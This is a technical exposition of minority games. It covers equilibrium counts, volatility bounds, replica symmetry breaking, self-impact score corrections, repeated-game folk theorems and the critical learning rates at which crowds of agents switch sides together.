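If players could use any of the 2^P possible tables, they could treat each pattern as a separate game, and any combination of one equilibrium per pattern would be an equilibrium of the whole game. Marsili and colleagues point out that the number of pure equilibria is then the number without patterns raised to the power P. With three players and two patterns, there are 36 pure equilibria, and σ² is 1 in each.

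Players who hold only two tables usually cannot reach such efficient states, and their strict equilibria can differ in volatility. Two players and three patterns are enough to show this. The first player's tables prescribe +1 for all patterns and −1 for all patterns. The second player's first table prescribes +1 for all patterns, but her second prescribes −1, −1 and +1, so she always plays +1 after the third pattern. Averaging A² over the patterns gives

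σ² = (6 + 4·m1·m2 + 2·m1)/3.

| Biases (m1, m2) | σ² | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1) | 0 | yes, strict |
| (+1, −1) | 1.33 | yes, strict |
| (0, −0.5) | 2 | yes, weak |
| (−1, −1) | 2.67 | no |
| (+1, +1) | 4 | no |

At (+1, −1) the players take opposite sides after the first two patterns but the same side after the third, and each loses 0.67 per round on average. At (−1, +1) neither would lose anything, but both have to switch tables to get there. If only the first player switched, she would lose 1.33 per round, and if only the second did, she would lose 2. The pair can therefore get stuck at an equilibrium that is worse for both. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point between the two strict ones, and its volatility is the same as if the players chose sides by coin toss.

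The average number of pure equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents, N. De Martino and Marsili found this for agents who each have two random tables. An assignment of tables to agents is an equilibrium if every agent's current table earns at least as much as her other one, given what everybody else is doing. They calculated how many of the 2^N assignments are equilibria, averaged over the random tables. For populations of up to 20 agents they also checked every assignment by computer, and the results agreed very well with the formula.

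Solving their equations at three values of α gives the following growth rates.

| α | Approximate number of pure equilibria | For 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | exp(0.50 N) | 10²² |
| 1 | exp(0.21 N) | 10⁹ |
| 10 | exp(0.14 N) | 10⁶ |

The numbers in the last column are only orders of magnitude. As α, the number of patterns per agent, approaches zero, the exponential growth rate of the number of equilibria approaches that of 2^N, the total number of assignments. The share of assignments that are equilibria therefore shrinks only slowly as the population grows when α is very small.

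### The lowest volatility an equilibrium can have

Minimising σ² is harder than minimising H, because σ² has exponentially many local minima instead of one. Replica symmetry, the assumption that all pairs of copies of the system are equally similar, may therefore not hold.

De Martino and Marsili found a clear sign that the simple assumption fails when they used it to calculate the entropy, the logarithm of the number of lowest states. Since all these states are pure, there must be at least one, so the entropy cannot be negative, but the calculation gives a negative value for every α. Physicists say that replica symmetry is broken, meaning that the copies fall into groups and pairs within a group must be treated differently from pairs across groups.

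De Martino and Marsili worked out the simplest version, which has one level of groups. Over most of the range of α, copies in the same group reach the same equilibrium, while copies in different groups reach equilibria that only partly agree. The exact solution probably needs infinitely many levels of groups within groups, but one level already matches the simulations very well.

The simpler calculation is still useful as a lower bound. According to Marsili and colleagues, the chance that any equilibrium falls below it becomes exponentially small as the population grows. For two tables per agent the bound is

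σ²/N ≥ [1 − 1/√(πα)]² for α above 1/π ≈ 0.318,

and zero for smaller α.

A rough argument explains the form of the formula. The P outcomes can be treated as the coordinates of a vector. If agents pick their tables blindly, the vector's length is about √(NP). Each agent can shorten it by choosing whichever of her two tables points more strongly against it. Along a given direction, a random table contributes an amount with mean 0 and variance 1, and the better of two such amounts averages 1/√π ≈ 0.56. All N agents together can therefore shorten the vector by about N/√π. Dividing the remaining length by √(NP) and squaring gives the formula.

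The bound is 0.04 at α = 0.5, 0.19 at α = 1, 0.36 at α = 2 and 0.68 at α = 10. In simulations with 128 patterns, Marsili and colleagues found that it was already a good approximation to the volatility of the equilibria that fully informed learners reach. The bound is too low at small α. With one level of groups, De Martino and Marsili found that the lowest σ²/N reaches zero only when α falls below about 0.09, not at 0.318.

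At α = 1, naive agents have a volatility σ² of 0.35 per agent and a predictability H of only 0.15. In a pure equilibrium, volatility is at least 0.19 per agent and H equals σ², so H is at least 0.19 too. Players in such an equilibrium can therefore lose less than naive agents, but they always leave more for an outsider to predict. Between α = 0.09 and α = 0.337, naive agents remove all predictability, while some remains in the pure equilibria.

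More tables help players who reach an equilibrium. With three tables, the 0.56 in the rough argument becomes 0.85, the average of the largest of three random numbers, and the bound at α = 1 drops to 0.02. With four tables, the bound drops to zero. Naive agents with four tables are already in the unpredictable phase at α = 1, where adding more tables raises their losses.

### Which equilibrium would rational players choose?

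In the game without patterns, players who know all the pure equilibria still have no way to agree on one if they cannot communicate. These equilibria differ only in who is on which side, and Kets observes that none stands out, since nobody can rank them by efficiency or by risk.

If all players are rational, know this about each other and are in the same position, one can argue that they should all choose the same strategy. The only equilibrium in which they do is the symmetric one, where everybody tosses a coin. It is also the most volatile equilibrium, and therefore has the largest total loss, because σ² is at most 1 in a pure equilibrium and never exceeds the number of mixers in any other.

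Marsili and Challet rank the equilibria in their family by efficiency. If two coin-tossers become an opposed pair, each improves from −1 to 0 and nobody else is affected, so equilibria with more pairs are more efficient. They conclude that players who could correlate their choices would naturally end up with as many pairs as possible. If players can't correlate their choices, they write, the equilibria differ too much for any conclusion to be drawn from rationality alone.

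The ranking also does not hold outside the family. With four players, a player known to always choose +1 earns 0.5 per round if the other three mix in response, but only 0 in an even split, so she would rather be the only one with a fixed side. Kets describes this as an incentive problem in addition to the coordination problem, because each player hopes to outsmart the rest and so has a reason to look for patterns in their play.

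Another way to select equilibria is to let players make small random errors and see which equilibria remain as the errors vanish. Kets and Voorneveld did this for three players, using a rule in which the odds of choosing a side rise exponentially with its expected payoff. The pure equilibria remain, as do those in which exactly one player randomises, choosing each side with equal probability. The equilibrium in which all three players randomise evenly also remains, although the replicator dynamics rules it out.

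They also studied players who give a best reply to some belief consistent with recent play and who repeat their last choice if both sides look equally good. Such players always settle on a pure equilibrium if they remember two rounds. If they remember only one, they can fail to settle, because after any majority larger than in a pure equilibrium they all choose the side that was just in the minority, and then they all switch sides every round.

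When agents hold different random tables, symmetry no longer singles out an equilibrium. Marsili and colleagues add that a player would need enormous calculations to find her best response, and even then would not know which of the exponentially many equilibria the others had in mind. In their model of fully informed learners, the starting scores determine which equilibrium the players reach.

### Equilibria of the repeated game

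The equilibria described so far are for a single round. When the game is repeated, players can also base their choices on past rounds, which adds equilibria far more wasteful than coin tossing.

*A folk theorem for minority games* (Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini, 2005) studies an odd number of players who repeatedly choose between two rooms. Each player in the less crowded room gets one euro, and after every round the players learn only which room was more crowded. The paper proves that if the game goes on forever, any feasible payoffs, meaning any averages that some sequence of choices could produce, are equilibrium payoffs. In one equilibrium, all players choose the same room in almost every round. Nobody wins in those rounds, and σ² is close to N², which is N times the coin-toss level.

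*Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals* (Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini, 2007) explains how players can punish someone for switching rooms even though they can't see that anyone has switched, or who it was. If everyone is in the left room, a player who moves to the right one wins a euro, and the announcement is still "left".

With three players, one step of their construction works as follows. The third player goes left, and the first two also go left, except that each goes right with a small probability. If the announcement is "left", they continue with some other equilibrium of the repeated game. If it is "right", each player repeats her latest choice forever. If one of the first two players goes right on purpose, she will probably win that round, but the other may also go right, and then both are stuck in the majority forever. The small probability is chosen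 so that this risk exactly offsets the gain from winning the round. Each such step produces an equilibrium with payoffs closer to zero. These steps bring the equilibrium payoffs arbitrarily close to every feasible payoff if the players are patient enough or the number of rounds is large enough.

The punishment works only because players remember their own past choices. If their choices can depend only on the public announcements, the worst equilibria disappear. For three players, the 2007 paper shows that the average number of winners per round is then at least 0.75. A round with one winner has A² = 1 and a round without a winner has A² = 9, so σ² is at most 3, the coin-toss level. For larger groups, the authors prove only that there is at least one winner every three rounds on average, and they suspect this bound is far from the best possible.

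The equilibria also depend on whether players may randomise. In *A Minority Game with Bounded Recall*, Renault, Scarsini and Tomala consider three players who may use their full memory but may not randomise. If all three were in the same room in a noticeable share of rounds, any one of them could move in those rounds and win. The announcement would stay the same, so the others would not react. Every equilibrium therefore has exactly one winner in almost every round, and σ² is 1.

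## What changes when agents allow for their own effect on the outcome?

Agents who correct their scores for their own impact can learn to play a Nash equilibrium without knowing anything about the other agents' tables. Their learning lowers volatility instead of predictability. When there are few patterns per agent, even a tiny correction eventually cuts volatility sharply.

### Two ways to correct the scores

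A naive agent scores her idle table with the A that actually occurred, although using that table might have changed A. The most direct remedy is to put the right A into the formula. If she took the action a and one of her tables prescribed the action a′, that table's score changes by

−a′ × [A − η(a − a′)] / P.

With η = 0 this is the naive rule. With η = 1 the bracket contains the value A would have had if she had used the table, so she scores every table by what it would really have earned. If her side is in the majority by one agent, she now subtracts 1 (before the division by P) from the score of an idle table that prescribed the opposite choice, instead of adding 1. With η between 0 and 1, agents allow for only part of their impact.

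This rule requires the agent to know how large the majority was. De Martino and Marsili point out in their 2006 review that an agent who learns only which side won cannot tell whether switching sides would have reversed the result. Marsili and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler correction, in which the agent scores all her tables naively and then adds a bonus of η/P to the table she has just used.

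With random tables, both corrections have the same effect in the long run. The first subtracts 2η from the idle table's score on the half of the patterns where the tables disagree, and the second adds a bonus of η to the score of the table in use in every round. If the tables differ on a share d of the patterns, the first correction averages 2dη per round, so the bonus matches it exactly only when d is one half. The bonus makes an agent mildly reluctant to change tables, and an agent with this habit behaves as if she understood her impact.

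### From predictability to volatility

The correction adds one term to the learning equation. In the naive game, an agent's score gap Δ changes at −½ times the slope of H. With the correction, the gap also moves by η/P towards the table in use whenever the two tables disagree. Since she uses the first table more often than the second by the amount m, this adds ηdm per unit of τ:

dΔ/dτ = −½ ∂H/∂m + ηdm.

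The new term is −½ times the slope of ηd(1 − m²). Slow learners therefore move downhill on the function

H_η = H + η Σ d(1 − m²),

where d is the quantity that the physics papers write as the mean of ξ². At η = 0 the function is H. At η = 1 it is σ², because the sum is exactly the random part of the volatility.

The 2006 review by De Martino and Marsili prints a minus sign in front of η, which would give 2H − σ² at η = 1. The review's next sentence correctly gives σ², and their 2001 paper has the plus sign. The function that Marsili and colleagues derived for the bonus rule differs from the one above only by a constant.

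At η = 1 the learning equation becomes the replicator dynamics, apart from the speed Γ, so slow learners settle at a Nash equilibrium. Marsili and colleagues also argue, more intuitively, that an exponential learner who knows what each option would have earned finds her best reply to any opponents whose behaviour is steady. If every agent does so, the result is an equilibrium. Their simulations with 128 patterns and 100 sets of random tables confirmed this.

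The agents stop at the first local minimum they reach, which may not be the lowest. *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a variant with many locations, where each agent can use only two. The agents freeze in states where nobody can improve her own position but the crowding is still far from its minimum.

Convergence also depends on the learning rate. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) shows that exponential learning at a fixed rate can fail to settle even when two players choose between two options. The two-agent game without patterns provides a simple example. Suppose both agents correct fully, always choose the side with the higher score, and start with score gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 in favour of +1. Both choose +1, and both gaps fall by 0.5. Both then choose −1, and the gaps return to 0.1 and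 0.2. The agents keep switching together forever, and each loses 2 in every round. In the full game, agents are less likely to switch together because their tables differ. In simulations, volatility was low at positive η even when agents always used their leading table.

### What the correction is worth to one agent

An agent gains by correcting her scores even if nobody else does. Naive scoring makes a table look worse the more she uses it, which keeps her choice bias down to the real payoff difference between her tables. A correction of η removes the share η of this effect, so her bias becomes

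m = (real payoff difference) / (1 − η),

or 1 if this formula gives more than 1.

The naive agent from the earlier examples, whose first table really earns 0.6 more per round than her second, uses the first in 80 per cent of rounds and so forgoes an average of 0.12 per round. With η = 0.2 she uses it in 87.5 per cent of rounds and forgoes 0.075. From η = 0.4 onwards she always uses it and forgoes nothing. An agent therefore needs the full correction only if her tables are almost equally good, in which case she loses little by using the worse one.

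Marsili and colleagues prove that, for any number of tables, an agent's average payoff never falls as η rises from 0 to 1 if the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. This explains why a single agent would want to correct her scores, but not what happens if everyone does. The effect on the group follows from the potential described in the previous section, because when one agent improves her payoff by changing her own choices, the others together gain as much as she does.

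Above η = 1, the agent overrates whichever table she is using. She still settles on one table, but it may be the wrong one. In the example, this can happen once η exceeds 1.6, because the bonus is then larger than the better table's real advantage (0.6) plus the amount by which naive scoring overrates an idle table (1). An early lead for the worse table then becomes permanent.

### The two minimisations compared

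Naive agents minimise the predictability H, while fully corrected agents minimise the volatility σ². The minima of H form one connected set. Above the critical α this set is a single point, and below it a small change in the starting scores moves the end state only a little. σ² has exponentially many minima, which are usually separate from one another. Marsili and Challet note that each of these minima is reached from its own range of starting scores, so a small change at the edge of a range leads the agents to a different equilibrium.

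In the game without patterns, even a small correction for an agent's own effect changes which states are stable. For naive agents, any set of biases that adds up to zero is a resting point. With any positive correction η up to 1 and an even number of agents, the only stable states are those in which half of the agents always choose +1 and half always choose −1, so the volatility σ² falls from order N to zero. With an odd number of agents, Marsili and Challet find that the remaining agent tosses a coin if η is below 1, and σ² is 1.

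The odd case also has an exception to the rule that the minima of σ² are separate. With three agents and η below 1, the stable states are the six arrangements of (1, −1, 0). At exactly η = 1, the third agent is indifferent between all values of m, and the minima join into the closed ring described in the previous section. Such exact ties are unlikely with patterns and random tables.

Fully corrected agents each stick to one table, so they avoid the noise that naive agents add by switching. The difference in losses between the two kinds of agent is greatest when many agents share a fixed number of patterns. The formulas from earlier sections give the following losses per agent for 64 patterns.

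| Agents | α | σ²/N, slow naive agents | Lower bound on σ²/N in the stable Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 190 | 0.337 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 800 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0 |

(The last naive value assumes that agents start without preferences.) Up to about 190 agents, newcomers reduce the average loss for both naive and corrected agents. Beyond that point, naive agents have removed all predictability, so additional agents can only add noise and the average loss rises. Corrected agents continue to improve, because each newcomer adds a fixed pattern of actions that can help to cancel the rest. Marsili and colleagues found in simulations that the average loss in equilibrium keeps falling as agents are added.

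### The jump at η = 0

Marsili and colleagues simulated 101 agents with values of η from −0.5 to 2, and Marsili and Challet repeated the experiment with slow and fast learners. With 64 patterns, α is 0.63, which is in the predictable phase. Volatility fell smoothly as η rose from 0 to 1. In theory, σ²/N is about 0.22 for naive agents and cannot be much below 0.08 in an equilibrium.

With 8 patterns, α is 0.08, which is in the unpredictable phase. Volatility dropped abruptly as soon as η exceeded zero, by a factor of more than 100 among agents who always used their leading table. With an odd number of agents, σ² cannot be less than 1, so before the drop these naive agents must have been losing at least about as much as coin-tossers. Slow naive learners start from just under half the coin-toss level, so their volatility drops less, but just as abruptly.

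Even a small η can affect which minimum the agents reach, because H has a flat set of minima in the unpredictable phase. With 101 agents and 8 patterns, the biases have to satisfy only eight conditions, one for each pattern, to make H zero. On this set, H_η equals the correction term, η Σ d(1 − m²). Making η smaller shrinks this term but does not change where it is lowest.

1. As long as more than eight agents still mix, they can shift their biases in some combination that leaves all eight averages at zero.
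2. Each term 1 − m² is an upside-down parabola. Moving along this combination in at least one of its two directions therefore lowers the sum.
3. The movement stops only when at most eight agents still mix. Since d is about one half, the random part of σ² is then at most about 4, compared with about 46 for slow naive agents.

Marsili and colleagues describe the same change starting from negative η. If η is slightly negative, agents mark down the table they have just used, and H_η has a single minimum, at which they mix as evenly as possible. At η = 0 this minimum widens into the whole flat set. For positive η only some of the set's extreme points remain minima. As η passes through zero, the lowest value of H_η changes continuously, but its location jumps, and so does σ².

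"As soon as" refers to the size of the correction, not to the time agents need. Only the correction moves the agents along the flat directions, so halving η roughly doubles the time slow learners take to reach the new state. An infinitesimal correction would take infinitely long to work.

The simulations agreed well with direct numerical minimisation of H_η for η between −0.2 and 0.5. Outside that range they differed somewhat, which Marsili and colleagues attribute to the small population.

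Above the critical α, H has a single minimum and no flat directions, so a small η shifts the minimum only slightly. Heimel and De Martino derived equations for this case in *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game* by following the learning process itself. The table below gives the values obtained by solving these equations at α = 1, except for the last row, which gives the bound for equilibria.

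| η | H/N | Random part of σ²/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1 | at least 0.19 | 0 | at least 0.19 |

The agents lose less because they switch less, and the outcome becomes slightly more predictable.

Agents in the same population can also correct by different amounts. Galla and De Martino (2007), in *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, studied populations in which a share q of the agents is naive and the others have values of η spread evenly between −1 and 0. H stays positive at every α if nobody is naive, but reaches zero at low enough α if any fixed share is naive, however small. The critical point comes when the number of naive agents who still switch equals the number of patterns, so the counting argument from the standard game still holds if it counts only the naive agents. They report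 that when some agents have a positive η, the starting scores begin to matter before H can reach zero, and the unpredictable phase does not appear.

### When the starting scores begin to matter

For α above 0.337, the stationary state remains unique if agents correct only weakly for their own effect on the outcome, but a strong correction creates many stationary states. The boundary between weak and strong correction is where two forces on the agents who still switch strategies balance. Let φ be the share of agents who are frozen, meaning they no longer switch.

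1. After a small disturbance, naive learning pulls the switching agents' scores back. Using random matrix theory, De Martino and Marsili find that the pull is weakest in one particular direction, where its strength is ½(1 − √((1 − φ)/α))².
2. The correction rewards each agent for whatever she is doing, so it pushes the scores further away from the stationary state, with strength η/2.
3. The state loses its stability when the push equals the weakest pull, which happens at

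1 − φ = α(1 − √η)².

For η = 0 this is the familiar condition that the share of switching agents equals α.

Heimel and De Martino reached the same line by finding when the game's long-run behaviour begins to depend on its early history. This line matches the one where replica symmetry breaks, after correcting a slip in De Martino and Marsili's 2001 calculation, which had 1 in place of 1 − φ. The slip made the replica-symmetry-breaking line start at α = 1 when η was close to zero, instead of at 0.337.

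They also found that the self-overlap has the same value, about 0.77, everywhere on the line. The frozen share is then the same too, about 66 per cent, as at the critical point of the naive game. The condition therefore simplifies to

η = (1 − √(0.3374/α))².

| α | The stationary state is unique up to η = | All agents use one table from about η = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
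| 1 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The last column is an estimate from Marsili and colleagues' formula η = 1 − 1/√(πα), which assumes replica symmetry in a region where that symmetry no longer holds. The better approximation by De Martino and Marsili confirms that, as η rises, the system first crosses the stability line, then enters a range with many stationary states in which some agents still mix tables, and finally reaches a point where each agent uses only one table. When α is below about 0.09, each agent uses only one table for any positive η.

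Agents can thus reach a Nash equilibrium without fully correcting their scores. If every agent has settled on one table at some η below 1, each agent's table must really be better than her other one by at least 1 − η, so nobody can gain by switching. If the margin were smaller, she would have switched back because of the remaining error in her scores. With a smaller η, agents can settle only in equilibria where every agent's table is better by a larger margin.

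Heimel and De Martino tested the boundary by running two copies of the same game, with 450 agents and identical tables but slightly different starting scores. As η increased and the self-overlap approached 0.77, the copies began to end in different states. The final state of the corrected game can therefore depend on the starting scores, but the same small disturbance had no lasting effect if it came after 500 updates. By then the frozen agents' score gaps were too large for the disturbance to change their choices, and the other agents soon returned to their old behaviour.

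Crossing the line has little visible effect on volatility when α is above 0.337. Below that value, the line is at η = 0, where the flat set makes volatility jump.

### Locking into a cycle

So far the patterns have been random. Using the true record of the last M winning sides instead makes little difference to naive agents, but a large difference to fully corrected ones. When every agent sticks to one table, a given pattern always produces the same actions, the same winner and therefore the same next pattern. Since there are only P patterns, one must eventually come up again, and from then on the game repeats the same cycle.

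Suppose, for example, that agents remember the last two rounds, and that −1 always wins after the record (−1, +1) and +1 always wins after (+1, −1). Once either record appears, the winning sides alternate forever, and the records (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) never occur again.

In simulations, Challet and colleagues found that the number of patterns in the cycle grows in proportion to √P. Marsili and colleagues explain this by treating each pattern's successor as randomly drawn. After k different patterns, the chance that the next one is a repeat is k/P. These chances add up to about k²/(2P), so a repeat becomes likely once k is of the order of √P. In the real game a pattern can lead to only two others, because the record shifts by one round, but this restriction matters little.

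Patterns that never occur cannot cause losses, so the agents need to coordinate only on the patterns in the cycle. With a memory of ten rounds and 1,024 agents, α is 1. A cycle of about √P = 32 patterns reduces the effective α to about 0.03, where the best equilibria have almost no volatility. If N grows while α stays fixed, the effective value √P/N shrinks further and σ²/N tends to zero. With random patterns at α = 1, σ²/N could not fall below about 0.19.

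On such a cycle, anyone who knows the record can predict every winner with certainty. The prediction brings little gain, however, because the majorities are small compared with those coin-tossers produce, and a newcomer's own entry reduces her gain by 1.

Some naive agents keep switching tables, which makes A fluctuate by about as much as its average after each pattern. Either side can then win after almost any pattern, so all patterns keep occurring and the game does not settle into a cycle. Marsili and colleagues expect cycles to appear at each α once η is large enough for every agent to settle on one table, but they did not calculate this threshold.

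## How can volatility be high when predictability is zero?

Below the critical α, the average outcome after each pattern is zero, but individual outcomes can be of any size. Their size depends on the agents' starting scores and on how fast the agents learn. When each agent has two random tables, volatility never exceeds half the coin-toss level if the agents learn slowly, but it can go far above the coin-toss level if they learn fast, because many of them switch tables at the same moment. The resulting swings have a regular order in time, which H does not measure.

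### Slow learners and their starting scores

When H is zero and learning is slow, volatility consists only of the noise in the agents' own choices:

σ²/N = (1 − Q)/2.

Setting H to zero leaves the self-overlap Q open, because many combinations of choice biases cancel the average outcomes equally well.

Suppose that 1,000 agents face 10 patterns, so α is 0.01, and that no agent starts with a preference. After each pattern, about 500 agents have no choice, and their forced actions typically add up to about 22 in one direction. The other 500 can cancel this by leaning slightly the other way. To do so across all ten patterns, a typical agent needs a choice bias of only about 0.1, which means using one table in 55 per cent of rounds. Q is then about 0.01 and σ²/N is 0.495. As α falls further, each agent has less bias to cancel, and σ²/N approaches one half. Since σ²/N is only 0.11 at the critical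 point, the loss per agent rises as α falls below that point, even with slow learning.

Agents who start with strong preferences do much better. In 2001, Marsili and Challet gave every agent the same initial lead for her first table and calculated what happens as this lead becomes very large. For slow learners, σ²/N then falls to zero in proportion to α, so if the number of patterns, P, stays fixed while agents join, the total loss stays constant. A rough reason is that there are only P averages to cancel. Cancelling them takes a number of agents proportional to P, and the rest can keep to their preferred tables without adding noise.

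In the game without patterns, a preference that all agents shared had no effect because learning removed it. Here, a shared preference helps because different agents' first tables are unrelated, so agents who all favour their first tables are committed to different lists of actions.

Volatility has a minimum at the critical α only when agents have weak or no starting preferences. Marsili and Piai note in *Colored minority games* that with strong preferences, volatility keeps falling as α decreases below that point.

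### How switching together adds to volatility

The formula for slow learners treats each agent's choice probabilities as steady. At a higher learning rate they fluctuate. Let δ be the difference between an agent's choice bias at a given moment and her long-run bias m. Volatility then has a third term, which both Marsili and Challet and the review by De Martino and Marsili give:

σ² = H + Σ d(1 − m²) + Σ c × (average of δδ′).

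The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different agents, whose fluctuations are δ and δ′. The number c is the average of x(μ)x′(μ) over patterns, where x(μ) is again the action in an agent's first table if her tables differ on μ, and 0 if they agree. It is positive if the two agents' first tables mostly prescribe the same action on patterns where both have a choice. The third term is positive if such agents also tend to lean towards their first tables at the same time.

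Whether this happens depends on how freely the score gaps can move. They can move in only P directions, one for each pattern. Above the critical α, fewer agents switch than there are patterns, so their gaps can fluctuate independently and the third term is zero. With 320 agents and 32 patterns, the gaps have only 32 directions in which to move, so they have to move together.

Marsili and Challet estimated the size of the effect by assuming that the average of δδ′ is proportional to c, with coefficient k. The third term is then k times the sum of c² over all pairs. With random tables c² averages 1/(4P), and there are about N² pairs, so the term is about kN²/(4P), or k/(4α) per agent. For fast learners k approaches a constant, so σ²/N grows like 1/α, and σ² grows like N² if the number of patterns stays fixed.

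| Agents below the critical α | σ²/N as α falls | σ² as agents join and P stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| slow, strong starting preferences | falls to 0 in proportion to α | stays constant |
| slow, no starting preferences | rises to 1/2 | grows like N |
| fast, no starting preferences | grows like 1/α | grows like N² |

The effect also feeds on itself, because larger swings in A make the scores fluctuate more, which makes the agents switch more. Marsili and Challet therefore had to find the value of σ² that reproduces itself. At α = 0.1 their solution matched direct simulations with 160, 320 and 640 agents over a wide range of learning rates. For small Γ they also derived an approximate formula, which at α = 0.1 gives

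σ²/N ≈ 0.44 × (1 + 2.4 Γ).

At Γ = 0.1, volatility is thus already about a quarter higher than for very slow learners. H is zero in both cases.

### Alternation in the game without patterns

The game without patterns shows how fast learning makes a crowd switch together. Suppose that nobody starts with a preference. All agents then always have the same score gap Δ. Let y = ΓΔ. Every agent has the choice bias tanh(y), so in a large population A is close to N·tanh(y), and one round changes y to

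y − Γ·tanh(y).

Marsili and Challet analysed this rule in their paper on toy markets. Near zero, tanh(y) is almost equal to y, so each round multiplies y by about 1 − Γ. If Γ is below 1, y shrinks without changing sign. If Γ is between 1 and 2, y changes sign every round but still shrinks. If Γ is above 2, each correction is more than twice as large as the error it corrects, so small swings grow.

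| Γ | y in successive rounds, starting at 0.1 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.08, 0.06, −0.05, … | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.15, 0.22, −0.32, 0.46, … | alternates between +0.89 and −0.89 |

The swings stop growing because tanh levels off. In the long run y jumps between +y* and −y*, where 2y* = Γ·tanh(y*). At Γ = 2.5, y* is 0.89 and tanh(y*) is 0.71, so about 86 of 100 agents choose the same side in one round and about 86 choose the other side in the next. Random imbalances can start the swings. When 100 agents toss coins, A is typically about 10, which moves y by 0.25.

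Over time A averages zero, so H is zero, just as it is for coin-tossers. But σ² is about 5,100, compared with 100 for coin-tossing. The three-term formula shows where this comes from. Each agent's long-run bias is zero, so the random part is 100, as it would be with coin tosses. In every round, all agents deviate from their long-run bias by 0.71 in the same direction, and the 9,900 ordered pairs together contribute 9,900 × 0.71², or about 5,000. (The printed formula in the toy-market paper is σ² = N²y*², which would give about 7,900. The later review correctly uses the tanh.)

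As Γ grows without limit, all players end up on the same side in every round, and σ² reaches N², the worst possible value. Very fast learners thus lose as much as players who all always choose +1, for whom H is also N², and differ from them only in changing sides together.

Different starting preferences protect against alternation as well as reducing noise. De Martino and Marsili show that the critical learning rate in this version is 2N/σ², where σ² is the volatility that slow learners with the same starting values of ΓΔ would reach. In the earlier example with two halves of 50 agents, σ² was 100, 79, 42 and 7 for starting values of 0, ±0.5, ±1 and ±2, so the critical rates are 2, 2.5, 4.8 and 28. The critical rate rises because a common shift in scores changes the behaviour of only a few agents when the two halves start far apart.

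These limits apply only to small disturbances. With starting values of ±2 and Γ = 20, the agents stay at rest if undisturbed, but they keep alternating if a disturbance first pushes all their scores far enough in one direction.

### The critical learning rate with patterns

In the full game the agents react again to a given pattern when it comes up next, on average P rounds later. Marsili and Challet asked whether a small disturbance to the score gaps has grown or shrunk by then. As in the game without patterns, the agents overshoot if they correct the disturbance by more than twice its size. The pull back towards the stationary state has a different strength in different directions, and the strongest pull causes the first overshoot. Random matrix theory gives its strength, and the critical learning rate is

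Γc = 4/[(1 − Q)(1 + √α)²],

where Q is the self-overlap of slow learners.

This formula assumes that the scoring rule divides A by N. If the rule divides by P instead, as it does in the rules given at the beginning, the critical rate is α times as large. The values for agents who start without preferences are as follows.

| α | σ²/N, slow learners | Γc if scores are divided by N | Γc if scores are divided by P |
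|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | close to 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 2.6 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 3.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.337 (critical) | 0.11 | 7.03 | 2.4 |

With division by N, the critical rate Γc starts at 4 for small α, falls to about 2.5 near α = 0.16, and then rises to about 7.03. The dip depends on the scale, since with division by P the critical rate rises throughout. The limit at small α is 4 rather than 2 because, with a single pattern, half of the agents hold two tables that prescribe the same action. Only the other half can react, so they can react twice as strongly before the crowd overshoots.

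The original game has an infinite learning rate, so it always exceeds this limit below the critical α. This is why volatility was very high in the early simulations with short memories.

In simulations, Marsili and Challet saw behaviour change gradually around the critical rate, less sharply than the formula suggests. They acknowledge in their 2001 paper that the calculation neglects the noise in the scores, does not describe what happens beyond Γc, and does not explain why crowds form only below the critical α. At α = 1, for example, the formula still gives a finite limit of 2.5, although volatility there does not depend on the learning rate. The argument about the number of directions in which scores can move explains why crowds do not form above the critical α.

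The formula does predict well how the critical learning rate depends on agents' initial preferences. Marsili and Challet compared five strengths of initial preference in simulations with 160 agents at α = 0.1. The predicted critical rate, with division by P, rose from 0.26 for the weakest preference to 2.10 for the strongest. When they measured Γ in units of this rate, the five volatility curves nearly coincided for fast learners.

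De Martino and Marsili write in a footnote to their paper on replica symmetry breaking that, for naive agents, minimising H gives correct results only if Γ is larger than Γc. They accidentally reversed the condition, which should be that Γ is smaller than Γc.

### The crowd after each pattern

Savit and colleagues explained step by step how a crowd forms in the original game, where each winner gets one point and agents always use the table with the better record.

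1. When a pattern comes up for the first time, the scores contain no information about it. The agents split almost evenly, with a difference of order √N. Suppose +1 wins.
2. Every table that prescribes +1 for this pattern gains a point. When the pattern comes up again, an agent who holds such a table tends to use it. Only agents whose tables both prescribe −1 are sure to choose −1, and they make up a quarter of the population. About 75 per cent choose +1, so −1 wins.
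3. Every table that prescribes −1 now gains a point. All tables have gained one point from this pattern, so at its third appearance the agents again split almost evenly.

Small and large majorities therefore alternate after each pattern. But under linear payoffs, the crowd in the example without patterns was the same size in every round.

The 75 per cent figure is realistic only if this one pattern determines which table leads. With many patterns, the gap between an agent's two scores is the sum of the results for all patterns on which her tables differ, so it is typically of order √P points. One more point changes the leading table only for agents whose scores are nearly tied, a fraction of order 1/√P of the population. The crowd then has about N/√P members, so σ² is of order N²/P and σ²/N is of order 1/α, which is the growth that Savit and colleagues had measured.

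A crowd can form almost at once. Heimel and Coolen calculated the first steps exactly for their version of the game, in which agents update their scores only after the combined effect of many rounds. If no agent starts with a preference, σ²/N is 1 before the first update. After the first update, it is about 1/(πα) for small α, which is 3.2 at α = 0.1 and 32 at α = 0.01.

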